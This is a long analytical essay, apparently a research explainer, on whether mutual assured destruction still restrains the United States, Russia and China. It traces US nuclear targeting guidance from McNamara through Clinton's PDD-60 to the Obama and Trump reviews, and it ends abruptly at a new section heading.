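# Mutual Assured Destruction After the Cold War: Does It Still Restrain the United States, Russia and China?

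## What mutual assured destruction means and what it is supposed to prevent

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other as a functioning society even after absorbing a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it sometime in the 1960s. Strategists expected it to prevent nuclear war because a country that attacked would be destroyed in return. People also use the phrase for a US policy of the same period, and much of the disagreement over whether MAD has ended comes from switching between the two meanings.

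### Silos, submarines and the reason to shoot first

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have 100 missiles in concrete silos and know where the other's silos are. Each missile carries five warheads that can hit separate targets, and two warheads aimed at one silo have a 95 percent chance of destroying it. Northland can fire 40 missiles, aim two warheads at every silo in Southland and expect about five silos to survive. It would still have 60 missiles.

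That attack is a first strike, meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before it can use them. Counterforce targeting aims at silos, bomber bases and command posts, while countervalue targeting aims at cities, industry and population. Southland's five remaining missiles carry 25 warheads, which can wreck 25 cities if they get through. Northland's leaders would probably find that loss far too great. In a bad crisis they might accept it, especially if they thought Southland was about to strike first, and Southland's leaders would be reasoning the same way. The two countries lack first-strike stability, which exists when neither side expects to do better by striking first, even in a crisis.

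Suppose each country also has four submarines at sea, each carrying 16 single-warhead missiles. Northland cannot aim at submarines it cannot find, so after the same attack Southland has 89 warheads left instead of 25. Southland has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive a first strike and still do unacceptable damage in reply, and this no longer depends on how well its silos hold up. Missiles on trucks help in a similar way, because a warhead takes up to half an hour to fly between continents and the truck may have moved by then.

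Northland can still try damage limitation, which means reducing the harm Southland's nuclear forces could do by destroying them before launch or intercepting them in flight. Suppose it learns to track submarines, builds interceptors and cuts the 89 warheads to 20. It would save many cities but still lose 20. Southland cannot tell whether Northland did this as insurance or to prepare for a first strike. One inexpensive response is launch on warning, in which Southland fires when its sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. Northland's warheads would then fall on empty silos. But Southland's leaders would have only minutes to decide, and they could start the war because of a faulty radar.

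Submarines did this job for the United States from early on. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara counted 41 Polaris submarines with 656 missile launchers, most of them under the sea at any given time. The strategist Henry Rowen writes in his introduction to Sokolski's *Getting MAD* (2004) that the early Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to threaten hardened silos. They were therefore useful mainly for retaliation.

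The Soviet Union was less comfortable because the US Navy could follow its missile submarines, while the Soviet Navy could not find American ones. Rowen suspects that this was the most important feature of the nuclear competition. Moscow did not have many quiet submarines until the 1980s, though it also built large protected forces on land, including mobile missiles. Harvey Sapolsky, in the same volume, even argues that accurate Trident missiles and submarine-hunting together gave Washington the possibility of a disarming first strike. A president could not have counted on such a strike succeeding, but mutual assured destruction was still lopsided for much of the Cold War.

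A second strike also requires more than surviving weapons. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, which looked ahead to the 1960s, notes that the missiles must still get through the enemy's defences, and that someone with the authority to decide must still be alive and in contact.

### A condition and a policy

The Northland example describes MAD as a condition. It depends on numbers, accuracy and hiding places, and it holds or fails whatever the two governments think of it. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky argued this in the 1970s against Fred Iklé, who wanted alternatives to deterrence by threat of massive retaliation. According to the Congressional Record's summary, Panofsky replied that neither technology nor strategy could alter the "mutual hostage relationship" between the superpowers.

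MAD as a policy is something a government chooses. Rowen reduces it to two rules: aim at people rather than weapons, and do not defend against the other side's weapons. A government might follow either rule because it thinks the rule wise, or only because the alternative would not work, and Rowen blames some of the confusion in the debate on mixing these reasons. A government accepts mutual vulnerability when it accepts that it cannot escape retaliation and will not try to. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which severely restricted missile defences, fitted that idea. The Soviet Union signed it, but Rowen thinks Soviet leaders rejected MAD as a policy and never considered vulnerability a good thing.

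A president can renounce the policy of MAD without changing the condition, because the missiles pointing at Washington remain just as destructive. The condition can also erode as one side's weapons improve, even if nobody renounces the policy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press described this kind of erosion in Foreign Affairs in 2006, when they wrote that the era of MAD was ending. They used MAD to mean the powers' "common vulnerability", and their evidence was a growing US arsenal, a decaying Russian one and a small Chinese one.

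### McNamara's criterion

The policy grew out of a budget fight in which McNamara needed a way to say how many missiles were enough. He favoured about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force wanted far more. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, who put the rival figures at anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000.

In September 1963 he asked General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to work out the forces required by 1969. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, describes the request. McNamara wanted the forces in separate blocks, so that he could see what each one bought:

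- enough to destroy the Soviet Union "as a viable society", which he put at 30 percent of its population and 50 percent of its industry;
- forces to limit damage to the United States by destroying the weapons that threatened it;
- forces for a full first strike, if anyone could show that such a strike was worthwhile and attainable.

He concluded that a full first strike was not attainable in the later 1960s. The other two ideas became assured destruction and damage limitation.

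According to Arms Control Wonk, McNamara started from 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, but the figures that lasted were 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the arithmetic behind them, taken from a book by two of McNamara's officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith. They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads reaching Soviet soil would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. With 200 warheads, the figures rose to 21 and 72 percent. The second hundred therefore added 6 percentage points to the share of the population killed, and beyond that the returns fell sharply relative to the cost.

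McNamara said in 1967 that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet Union's population and half of its industry. His own analysts estimated more industrial damage from half as many warheads, which suggests how rough these calculations were.

Nobody derived the thresholds from evidence about Soviet leaders, either. Enthoven and Smith describe them as McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted. Jeffrey Lewis, in *The Fifty-Megaton Elephant in the Room*, calls the exercise a thought experiment for sizing forces. He says McNamara did not know whether 400 megatons would deter another Stalin, only that bomb number 401 would add almost nothing. Rowen agrees that assured destruction was a capability and never a plan of operations. It succeeded in limiting the Air Force's requests, but it was a guess, though a conservative one, about what frightens a government.

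### An insulting acronym

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, opposed the policy and coined the acronym MAD to imply that it was insane. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* credited him with the acronym as early as the 1970s. Accounts date the coinage anywhere from 1962 to 1969, but the early date seems unlikely because McNamara's Pentagon was still working out the underlying phrase in 1963.

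Brennan objected partly on moral grounds, because a US reply would mostly kill Soviet civilians who had no part in the decision to attack. He thought that if the country had to live with such a system for a while, "we should be seeking ways out of it, not ways to enshrine it". He also made a strategic case with two Hudson colleagues in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972). They argued that the doctrine relied on Soviet leaders sharing it, which those leaders showed little sign of doing, and that it offered little guidance on what the United States should do if deterrence failed. They cited McNamara's 1968 estimate that some possible wars in the mid-1970s would kill 120 million Americans without missile defences, and between 10 and 40 million with defences costing $10 to 20 billion.

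The estimate depended heavily on assumptions about the Soviet response. Supporters of assured destruction expected Moscow to add enough missiles to swamp any defence. Brennan and his colleagues thought Moscow was at least as likely to build its own defences, which would leave both populations safer. Enthoven and Smith's office found that deaths would be very high on both sides with no defence, with 25 cities defended, or with about 52 defended.

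### What the war plans aimed at

Charles Fairbanks writes in a chapter of Sokolski's volume that most American nuclear weapons were aimed at military targets rather than cities from almost the beginning of the Cold War, and that MAD never became US strategy in practice.

The first unified US war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan of 1961, shows that aiming at military targets would not have spared civilians. It required a 95 percent assurance of destroying targets that directly threatened the United States, and it gave the alert force more than 1,700 weapons. It also targeted cities, 199 with the alert force and 295 with the full force, because they contained munitions works, rail yards and headquarters. According to the Joint Chiefs' report that Burr summarises, the full attack would have killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people.

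The same report estimated that even a pre-emptive US attack would severely damage only 42 percent of Soviet strategic attack forces, too few to disarm the Soviet Union. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) disagreed, arguing that in the late 1950s and early 1960s the United States could still have struck first and limited Soviet retaliation to a tolerable level. If the Joint Chiefs were right, the US homeland remained vulnerable despite the counterforce war plan.

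McNamara tried to make the plan more selective. In 1962, at the University of Michigan, he said publicly that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not its civilians. The weapons needed for this proved ruinously expensive. Fairbanks notes that missiles were then so inaccurate that planners had to assign between 4 and 14 of them to each hardened silo. Later presidents asked for limited nuclear options, plans to use a few nuclear weapons, often of low yield, in a regional war. Burr reports that the military planners in Nebraska ignored those instructions for a long time when drafting war plans.

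Later directives to aim at military forces continued what planners had been doing since before anyone coined the term MAD.

### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who says that MAD still constrains the great powers may be making any of four claims:

1. Each side could still retaliate devastatingly after a first strike.
2. The leaders on each side believe this.
3. That belief prevents nuclear war.
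4. It also prevents conventional war between them, or eases their rivalry.

Each of these claims can easily be true without the next. McNamara insisted that the capability must be both real and credible, because a leader can be wrong about it. Around 1960, Khrushchev got a great deal of political use out of a missile lead that others believed in but that did not exist. Leaders can also be slow to recognise what existing weapons can do. Soviet officers told American interviewers after the Cold War that the simulated results of a US first strike, in a 1972 exercise, had shocked the Soviet leadership. John Battilega, who reports the interviews in Sokolski's volume, dates the final abandonment of pre-emptive strikes in Soviet doctrine to 1985–91, about twenty years after McNamara's speech.

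Nuclear war is still possible even when each side correctly believes that the other could destroy it in retaliation. McNamara told Taylor in 1963 that assured destruction should prevent a deliberate resort to general war and leave the United States "exposed only to the danger of miscalculation". That danger includes false alarms, unauthorised launches and a leader who thinks the other side's missiles are already on the way.

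Being able to retaliate with nuclear weapons protects a country least against conventional war. If Northland sends troops into a disputed border valley, Southland's submarines could destroy Northland's cities that afternoon. Southland's president will not give the order, because Northland's submarines would then destroy Southland, and no valley is worth that. Northland's generals know this, so Northland can take the valley even though Southland's submarines all work. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller wars less risky and so more likely. It rests on a problem of credibility that game theorists have studied at length, namely why anyone should believe a threat that would be suicidal to carry out.

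Nuclear-armed states have fought each other. China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons, though China's ability to strike back was doubtful. India and Pakistan attacked deep inside each other's territory in May 2025, in what Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes as their most serious conflict of this century. The nuclear weapons on both sides did not prevent the fighting. They may have helped keep it from escalating, but that is much harder to show.

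Nobody can observe deterrence because it is an event that did not happen, the historian Francis Gavin writes in Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov's *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age*. Great-power wars of conquest have largely disappeared since 1945, and Gavin finds it hard to imagine that nuclear deterrence did not play the central role. But he grants that economic ties, changed norms and the cost of conventional war are rival explanations. Researchers therefore need archives and statistics to judge whether nuclear weapons transformed world politics, because warhead counts can only show whether retaliation is possible.

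### Two popular answers

In November 1997, the Clinton administration's Presidential Decision Directive 60 (PDD-60) changed the employment guidance, the president's classified instructions on what nuclear weapons are for and what the war plans must achieve. Many people say the administration ended MAD, mainly through this directive. They are treating MAD as a policy that a president could repeal, and they have to explain how a change in American instructions could alter what Russian missiles would do to American cities.

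The other popular answer is that MAD still restrains the great powers as it always has, because the submarines are still at sea. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the usual history behind this view, that MAD has limited great-power conflict since the late 1950s, although he thinks a large lead in AI could change that. Defenders of this answer have to show that retaliation is as certain now as it was when McNamara spoke, even though accuracy and sensors have improved for decades and China is now a third power. They also have to show that leaders who expect retaliation hold back because of it.

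## What the Clinton directives of the 1990s changed

Presidents rarely choose nuclear targets themselves. A president signs a directive of a few pages, and the secretary of defense expands it into a longer document called the Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then set criteria for targets and damage, and planners at a military headquarters in Nebraska write the war plan. From 1961 to 2003 that plan was called the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). PDD-60 changed the presidential directive that begins this process. Its effect depends on what earlier presidents had asked for and how much of that the planners had carried out.

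### From one huge attack to a choice of attacks

The first SIOP gave a president very little choice. It combined strikes on the Soviet Union with strikes on China, and planners separated them only in the 1961–62 revision, according to the Nautilus Institute (2015), a US research group. Planners continued to work from lists of targets and calculate the force each one needed, which inflated their requirements.

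Richard Nixon wanted smaller attacks to choose from, so in January 1974 he signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). In April his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered plans for limited, selective and regional strikes. Schlesinger also kept the large attacks, which had to do moderate damage to about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese war-supporting economy, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). He wanted to slow the enemy's recovery after the war, whereas McNamara had counted destroyed factories as a punishment severe enough to deter.

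Few of the smaller options materialized. In 1977 Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported that most options were still "massive in both direct and collateral damage". He thought a president who could fight only an all-out "spasm war" was more likely to end up in one.

Carter responded in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). He told planners to aim the first retaliatory strikes mainly at Soviet nuclear forces, command posts, armies and the industries that supported them, and to prepare strikes on political control and general industry that he could hold in reserve. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant and the main drafter, imagined commanders using new reconnaissance systems to find a target, strike it, check the damage and look for another. He expected the search for targets worth a warhead to take days or weeks. Defense Secretary Harold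 Brown doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited.

Carter's advisers also disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was the real deterrent, while Brown put more weight on threats to the leadership and the armed forces. Brzezinski, one of the chief sponsors of PD-59, therefore shared McNamara's view of deterrence. He wanted the smaller options because he doubted a president would be ready for a crisis without them.

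### "Must prevail"

Ronald Reagan replaced PD-59 in October 1981 with National Security Decision Directive 13 (NSDD-13), now public as the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. The first aim was still to deter an attack. If that failed, Reagan wrote, the United States and its allies "must prevail", and he wanted forces and communications that could last through a nuclear war of indefinite length. He ranked the Soviet targets in this general order:

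1. nuclear forces and their command systems;
2. the national political and military leadership;
3. all other military forces;
4. industry that directly supported military operations;
5. the rest of the industrial economy.

Planners had to be able to spare the Soviet leadership and wider economy for a long time, so that Soviet leaders would still have a government and factories to lose and a reason to stop before attacking American cities. A "Secure Reserve Force" would preserve the American ability to destroy both while the two sides attacked each other's military targets. Reagan's strategy for prevailing therefore depended on assured destruction, held in reserve as a bargaining tool.

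Probably no one ever had the forces to do this. Odom, who thought Reagan had copied the thrust of PD-59 without understanding it, later wrote that "little or nothing of consequence was done" to pursue the doctrine. Throughout the period, directives are limited as evidence because they show what a president asked for, which the war plan often did not follow.

### The review of 1994

The war plan also changed enormously while Reagan's order to prevail remained formally in force. Kristensen (1998), in *Nuclear Futures*, a study based partly on documents he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that the SIOP went from 10,000 targets to about 2,000 after 1989. General Lee Butler, who commanded the nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said that planners had dropped global war with the Soviet Union as their main assumption as early as October 1989. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush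 took the strategic bombers off alert and withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships.

The Clinton administration began a Nuclear Posture Review in October 1993. Ashton Carter, the assistant secretary of defense in charge, had spoken of eventually eliminating nuclear weapons, and officers at Strategic Command in Nebraska expected what they called an uphill battle with him. A few weeks before the review ended, they discovered that the force they preferred was not among the eight under consideration. Their commander, Admiral Henry Chiles, warned that the triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers was in danger, but it survived. The review took eleven months and 55,000 working hours but produced no written report. In Kristensen's judgment, it essentially adopted force plans that Strategic Command had drawn up years before.

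Clinton approved the results on 21 September 1994 in Presidential Decision Directive 30 (PDD-30), *U.S. Nuclear Posture and Policy on Nuclear Arms Control*. He chose 14 missile submarines, 20 B-2 and 66 B-52 bombers, and between 300 and 500 land-based Minuteman missiles. These forces had to be big enough to "hold at risk a broad range of assets" that hostile leaders valued, and to convince those leaders that seeking a nuclear advantage was futile. Clinton did not change the public policy, in place since 1978, on when the United States might use nuclear weapons.

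Clinton's PDD-30 instructed the Pentagon to deter nuclear war and did not mention prevailing in one. But he left NSDD-13 in force for three more years, so the Pentagon still had an older presidential instruction to win a nuclear war if deterrence failed.

### What is known about PDD-60

PDD-60, which Clinton signed in November 1997, removed that contradiction. Its text is still secret, and the Federation of American Scientists, in *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy Guidance*, gives its classification as Top Secret / Extremely Sensitive Information and expects it to stay that way for many years. The Clinton Presidential Library's public list, *Presidential Directives*, includes PDD-30 and the later PDD-66 but not PDD-60. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns for disarmament, reports in *New U.S. Guidelines on Nuclear Warfare Should Be Released to the Public* that the directive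 is apparently only four pages long.

Officials talked about it fairly freely, however. Edward Warner, an assistant secretary of defense, gave the fullest account in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 31 March 1998, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Warner* (1998). Robert Bell, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, explained the policy to reporters, notably in an interview for the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* and on the television programme NewsHour. Disarmament Diplomacy printed extracts from the NewsHour interview as *Interview on US Nuclear Presidential Policy Directive* (1998). Both men were defending the policy and had no reason to dwell on its awkward parts, but on most points their account can be compared with the declassified text of 1981.

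| | Reagan's NSDD-13 (1981) | Clinton's PDD-60 (1997), as officials described it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim if deterrence fails | Prevail, and end the war on favourable terms | Reply in a way that fits the attack |
| Length of the war | Indefinite, with a reserve force that lasts | No forces for repeated exchanges over weeks or months |
| Damage | Enough to deny the enemy its political and military goals | "Unacceptable damage" to what the enemy values most |
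| Choice of attacks | Prepared options, withheld strikes and new plans at short notice | A range from a limited strike to a general one |
| Launch on warning | No reliance on it, but keep Soviet planners guessing | No reliance on it, but keep the ability to respond promptly |
| Forces | The triad, with theatre nuclear weapons | The triad, with survivable command |

The main change is in the row on the length of the war. Officials described the old goal as "winning a protracted nuclear war", a fair paraphrase, although Reagan's text does not use the word "winning". *US Drops Doctrinal Commitment to Winning Protracted Nuclear War* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997) quotes Bell telling reporters that few people had ever believed in it: "It wasn't clear you had a nation left."

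One sentence of PDD-60 is public, because Clinton quoted it in PDD-66, the White House's *U.S. Nuclear Posture and Policy on Further Reductions in Nuclear Forces* (1998). He wrote that US nuclear forces deter massive and limited nuclear attacks while also "contributing to deterring major conventional aggression and attacks employing chemical and biological weapons". The sentence matters because the press and the administration disagreed about whether the chemical and biological part was new. The Associated Press, in *Clinton decides U.S. could go nuclear against chemical, biological attackers* (1997), presented it as a decision Clinton had just made, while Bell insisted that the policy on first use had not changed.

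The policy on first use was a promise with exceptions. Since 1978 the United States had said that it would not use nuclear weapons against countries without them, and Bell listed three cases in which the promise did not apply:

- the enemy was itself a nuclear power;
- the enemy was not in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from having nuclear weapons;
- the enemy attacked in alliance with a nuclear power.

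A country such as Iraq, which the United States suspected of breaking the treaty, already fell outside the promise. Both accounts can therefore be right. Clinton did not add an exception, but he gave the chemical and biological threat much more space than Reagan had, or "more ink", as Bell put it. A president who wants nuclear weapons to help deter a conventional invasion has to keep the option of using them first. According to the Washington Post's report, which Bell confirmed in substance, Clinton kept that option against Russia as well.

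The Post also reported that the planners could add targets in China if a conflict was under way or looked likely. China had been in and out of the main war plan, the SIOP, for decades. The National Security Archive suggests that Carter may have removed it with PD-59, while the Nautilus Institute attributes the removal to Reagan's NSDD-13. The text of NSDD-13 is consistent with removal, because in it Reagan told planners to rely as much as possible on theatre weapons and the reserve force against enemies outside the Soviet bloc. A Defense Nuclear Agency study found in 1981 that the United States did not seem to have a specific concept for targeting China. After PDD-60, which also lowered the war plan's ambitions against Russia, Strategic Command put China back into the SIOP, according to the Nautilus Institute's *China in US Nuclear War Planning* (2000).

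### How a goal turns into a number of warheads

Clinton rewrote the guidance because he wanted an arms treaty, not because of a new theory of deterrence. The old goals required too many warheads for such a treaty.

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited each side to 6,000 deployed strategic warheads, under its counting rules, by the end of 2001. START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the limit to between 3,000 and 3,500, but the Russian parliament had not ratified it. Bell said the administration thought the parliament would approve START II only if it expected a further treaty to follow. At Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that START III should set the limit at 2,000 to 2,500 by the end of 2007.

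Guidance affects these numbers through simple arithmetic. Planners need enough warheads to reach every target, plus any that they must hold in reserve, and they have to allow for the ones that an enemy would destroy first or that would fail:

deployed warheads = (warheads on targets + reserve) ÷ share that survives and works

A hypothetical war plan might assign one warhead to each of 1,000 ordinary targets and two to each of 500 missile silos, for a total of 2,000. If the president also wants 500 in reserve for a long war, and 60 percent of the force would survive and work, the country must deploy 2,500 ÷ 0.6, or about 4,170 warheads. Without the reserve, the requirement falls to about 3,330. If planners can also drop half the ordinary targets, it falls to 2,500. The requirement falls in this example because the president asks for less, while the weapons and the enemy stay the same.

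The actual target lists and survival rates are secret, but the argument followed these lines. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Clinton that the forces could not carry out the goals of 1981 with the 2,000 to 2,500 warheads under discussion for START III. The Arms Control Association dates this warning to early 1997. Janne Nolan, in a study published by Brookings, dates it to February 1996 and says it concerned START II's 3,000 to 3,500 warheads. Bell's recollection that the rethinking began about a year before January 1998 favours the later date. The difference in numbers matters less, because goals that could not be met with 3,500 warheads could not be met with 2,500 either.

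Bell added that he was not sure any force could ever have met the 1981 goals. If he was right, the old guidance could justify almost any number of weapons.

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki on a range of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, after the Joint Chiefs had assured Clinton that they could deter a nuclear strike at that level. The new guidance and the detailed Pentagon review came later. Warner told the Senate that analysis under the guidance showed the range to be enough, and Clinton based the START III limit in PDD-66 on the May 1998 review, which supported it. Like McNamara's thresholds in the 1960s, the range was partly a political choice that the analysis then had to fit.

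### The claim that Clinton ended MAD

MAD remained a condition after PDD-60 because Russia still had thousands of strategic warheads. In December 1997, one month after the directive, the Russian government adopted a national security concept that called for nuclear forces able to guarantee planned damage to any aggressor.

PDD-60 also moved stated US policy closer to MAD. Clinton dropped the goal of prevailing in a long nuclear war, which was the part of the old guidance most at odds with MAD. He kept the requirement that the United States be able to do unacceptable damage in reply to an attack, which is the core of McNamara's idea. *One Step Forward*, an Arms Control Association editorial, welcomed the change for relieving the Joint Chiefs of "an impossible task". It also answered critics who wanted Clinton to renounce deterrence against Russia and China, arguing that deterrence is "a fact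 of life" wherever nuclear weapons and possible enemies exist, and that a president cannot repudiate it.

The claims that deterrence was now the only role for US nuclear weapons and that the country was moving closer to a promise never to use them first went too far in the other direction. The sentence Clinton quoted in PDD-66 about conventional, chemical and biological attacks does not support these claims.

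If MAD was weakening in the 1990s, the cause was the balance of nuclear forces. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, argued on NewsHour that this balance probably favoured the United States more than at any time since the early 1960s. He thought Washington now posed a greater war-winning threat to Russian nuclear forces than it had under Reagan's war-winning doctrine. Blair's comparison shows how little the wording of the guidance reveals about whether the United States could actually have disarmed Russia, which is a matter for calculation.

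### Absorbing a first strike

People who thought Clinton had weakened the country read PDD-60 as an order to absorb a Russian first strike and give up any prompt reply. The administration did use the word "absorb". Bell said the forces must be able to "absorb a nuclear strike" and still have enough left to deter. He also said US policy was to "confirm that we are under nuclear attack with actual detonations before retaliating".

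Bell was describing what the forces had to be able to survive, which is the ordinary requirement for a second-strike capability. The policy also predated Clinton. In 1981 Reagan wrote that it would "remain our policy" not to rely on launching missiles irrevocably on warning, though he wanted Soviet planners to be very unsure what he would do. Carter had allowed a prepared option for launching vulnerable land-based missiles on warning. Brown insisted on including it in PD-59, over the objections of White House staff who thought it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

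Clinton kept the same combination. Warner testified that the United States would not rely on launch on warning but would keep the ability to respond promptly to any attack, so that an enemy could not be sure of catching missiles in their silos. Nolan goes further, writing that the new guidance still required forces to be prepared to launch large or small strikes in response to a warning. That is hard to reconcile with Bell's statement about waiting for detonations. The likeliest explanation seems to be that Bell meant what the government intended to do and Nolan meant what the forces had to be ready to do, since Bell himself said that the United States had always had the technical capability to launch on warning.

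The worry about weakness is still reasonable. A president who waited for explosions before retaliating could lose most of the 550 land-based missiles the United States then had, and perhaps the chain of command. But the country also had 18 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, and an attacker could not destroy those at sea in the same strike. Blair worried instead about an accidental launch. He said both countries kept thousands of weapons ready for immediate launch, and a Russia that was losing control of its arsenal was more likely to fire by accident than on purpose. He wanted both sides to take weapons off alert within months. Bell denied that the American posture was a hair trigger and cited General Eugene Habiger, then head of Strategic Command, who had inspected Russian nuclear sites in October 1997 and come back confident in their security. Warner said officials were studying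 ways to reduce the risk of a launch on false warning but had decided nothing.

### Counterforce, old and new

Counterforce targeting also predated PDD-60 and was as old as the SIOP. Clinton's phrase about the assets an enemy values most is broad enough to cover missile silos, bunkers, factories and a ruling party. Nolan found that the United States still aimed for a high probability of destroying Russian nuclear forces and command centres after the Cold War, though its target lists had become shorter.

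The change that Kristensen objected to was in the list of countries. He argues that during the 1990s the United States extended nuclear planning to states such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, on the grounds that they had or wanted chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. He has a good deal of evidence for this:

- Defense Secretary Richard Cheney instructed the military in January 1991 to plan nuclear operations against countries capable of developing such weapons.
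- The SIOP that took effect in June 1992 was the first to include such targets in the Third World formally.
- Strategic Command found in 1992 that some of its main targeting systems did not work south of the equator, and began a new planning system that could produce attacks anywhere at short notice.
- In 1996 the Pentagon chose a modified bomb, the B61-11, as its preferred weapon against a suspected underground chemical plant in Libya.

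The Clinton administration promised in April 1995 not to use nuclear weapons against members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had none. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a doctrine that endorsed planning for such use. Kristensen thought this would give the targeted governments a reason to build nuclear weapons. General Butler, who had set up much of the new planning, later called nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attacks an "outmoded idea", because conventional weapons could punish an attacker with far less harm to civilians and neighbouring countries.

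Bell's exception for countries not in good standing weakens the charge that the United States was breaking its word, but it also lets Washington decide which countries the promise covers. Warner defended the ambiguity. He repeated that the United States could retaliate devastatingly without nuclear weapons, but said it would not rule out any capability in advance.

Most of this planning began under Bush, according to Kristensen's own dates. Clinton had told the Pentagon in PDD-30 to support conventional responses to such attacks in regional wars, but in 1997 he approved what the planners were already doing. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the colonels had worked out what they wanted and the White House was "catching up with that". The planning hardly affected whether Russia could retaliate against the United States.

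### Nearer to assured destruction

PDD-60 brought presidential guidance closer to assured destruction than it had been under NSDD-13. Bell described a force that could survive a first strike and make any attack futile without needing to fight on for months, which is close to McNamara's description.

Clinton's planners still wanted at least 2,000 warheads, far more than McNamara's 400 one-megaton ones. Most of the 2,000 were much less powerful and many might not survive an attack, but planners wanted the larger number mainly because they had to cover military targets and provide a range of options. Clinton also cared how US forces compared with Russia's, and warned in PDD-66 that a large imbalance could tempt an aggressor and that US forces must not look "inadequate or inferior". The concern was real, since Warner estimated that Russia had about ten times as many non-strategic nuclear weapons.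 But the comparison would matter much less to a government that judged its forces only by the damage they could do after being attacked.

The arsenal itself hardly changed in the meantime. Clinton wrote in PDD-66 that the United States would stay essentially at START I levels until START II took effect, and that formal talks on START III would wait for Russian ratification. The Russian parliament ratified START II in 2000, with conditions, but the treaty never entered into force and the two countries never concluded START III. The next administration therefore inherited guidance suited to 2,500 warheads and an arsenal more than twice that size.

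## US nuclear guidance from 2001 to the 2026 review

George W. Bush's administration wanted far fewer warheads than START I allowed, and it was willing to cut without a long negotiation. Its Nuclear Posture Review, finished in December 2001, set a goal of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by 2012. Bush and Vladimir Putin wrote the same range into the Moscow Treaty five months later.

A posture review explains in general terms what nuclear weapons are for and which forces the country should keep. The employment guidance is narrower and secret, but by law the president must report to Congress at least 60 days before putting a changed employment strategy into effect. The Pentagon has released unclassified versions of these reports, such as the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2020). These versions and the posture reviews are the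 main public evidence of what presidents since 2001 have asked for.

### Bush and Obama

The Bush administration classified its 2001 Nuclear Posture Review, but extracts leaked within months. In the public foreword, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote that the United States would stop sizing its forces as though Russia were "merely a smaller version of the threat posed by the former Soviet Union". The leaked text described a conflict with Russia as "plausible" but "not expected". It listed China as a country that could be involved in an "immediate or potential contingency", and gave a confrontation over Taiwan as an example of an immediate one.

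Bush also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, rejecting MAD as a policy more openly than Clinton had, though mutual vulnerability remained.

The administration called its approach of making different threats against different enemies "tailored deterrence", a phrase later administrations kept. Woolf (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons in U.S. National Security Policy*, a report for Congress, noted that hardly anyone in Congress or the public had discussed the idea, which left it unclear how it differed from Cold War strategy.

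Barack Obama, who wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, issued employment guidance in June 2013. He told planners to maintain "significant counterforce capabilities" and not to rely on a "counter-value" or "minimum deterrence" strategy. Under minimum deterrence, a country keeps a small force and usually threatens cities with it. The Arms Control Association's *Falling Short of Prague* called the changes in the guidance "relatively small adjustments".

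Obama's guidance also barred planners from intentionally targeting civilians, but the 1961 war plan had shown that such a rule does not protect people who live near the targets.

Obama concluded that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third below the level in New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550. A cut of a full third would have left about 1,000. He wanted Russia to make cuts too, but neither country did.

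Trump's officials were much less interested in reductions than Obama's, but agreed with them on targeting. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, notes that the Pentagon rejected minimum deterrence, radical cuts and taking missiles off alert in both 2013 and 2020.

### Limited options and a second large rival

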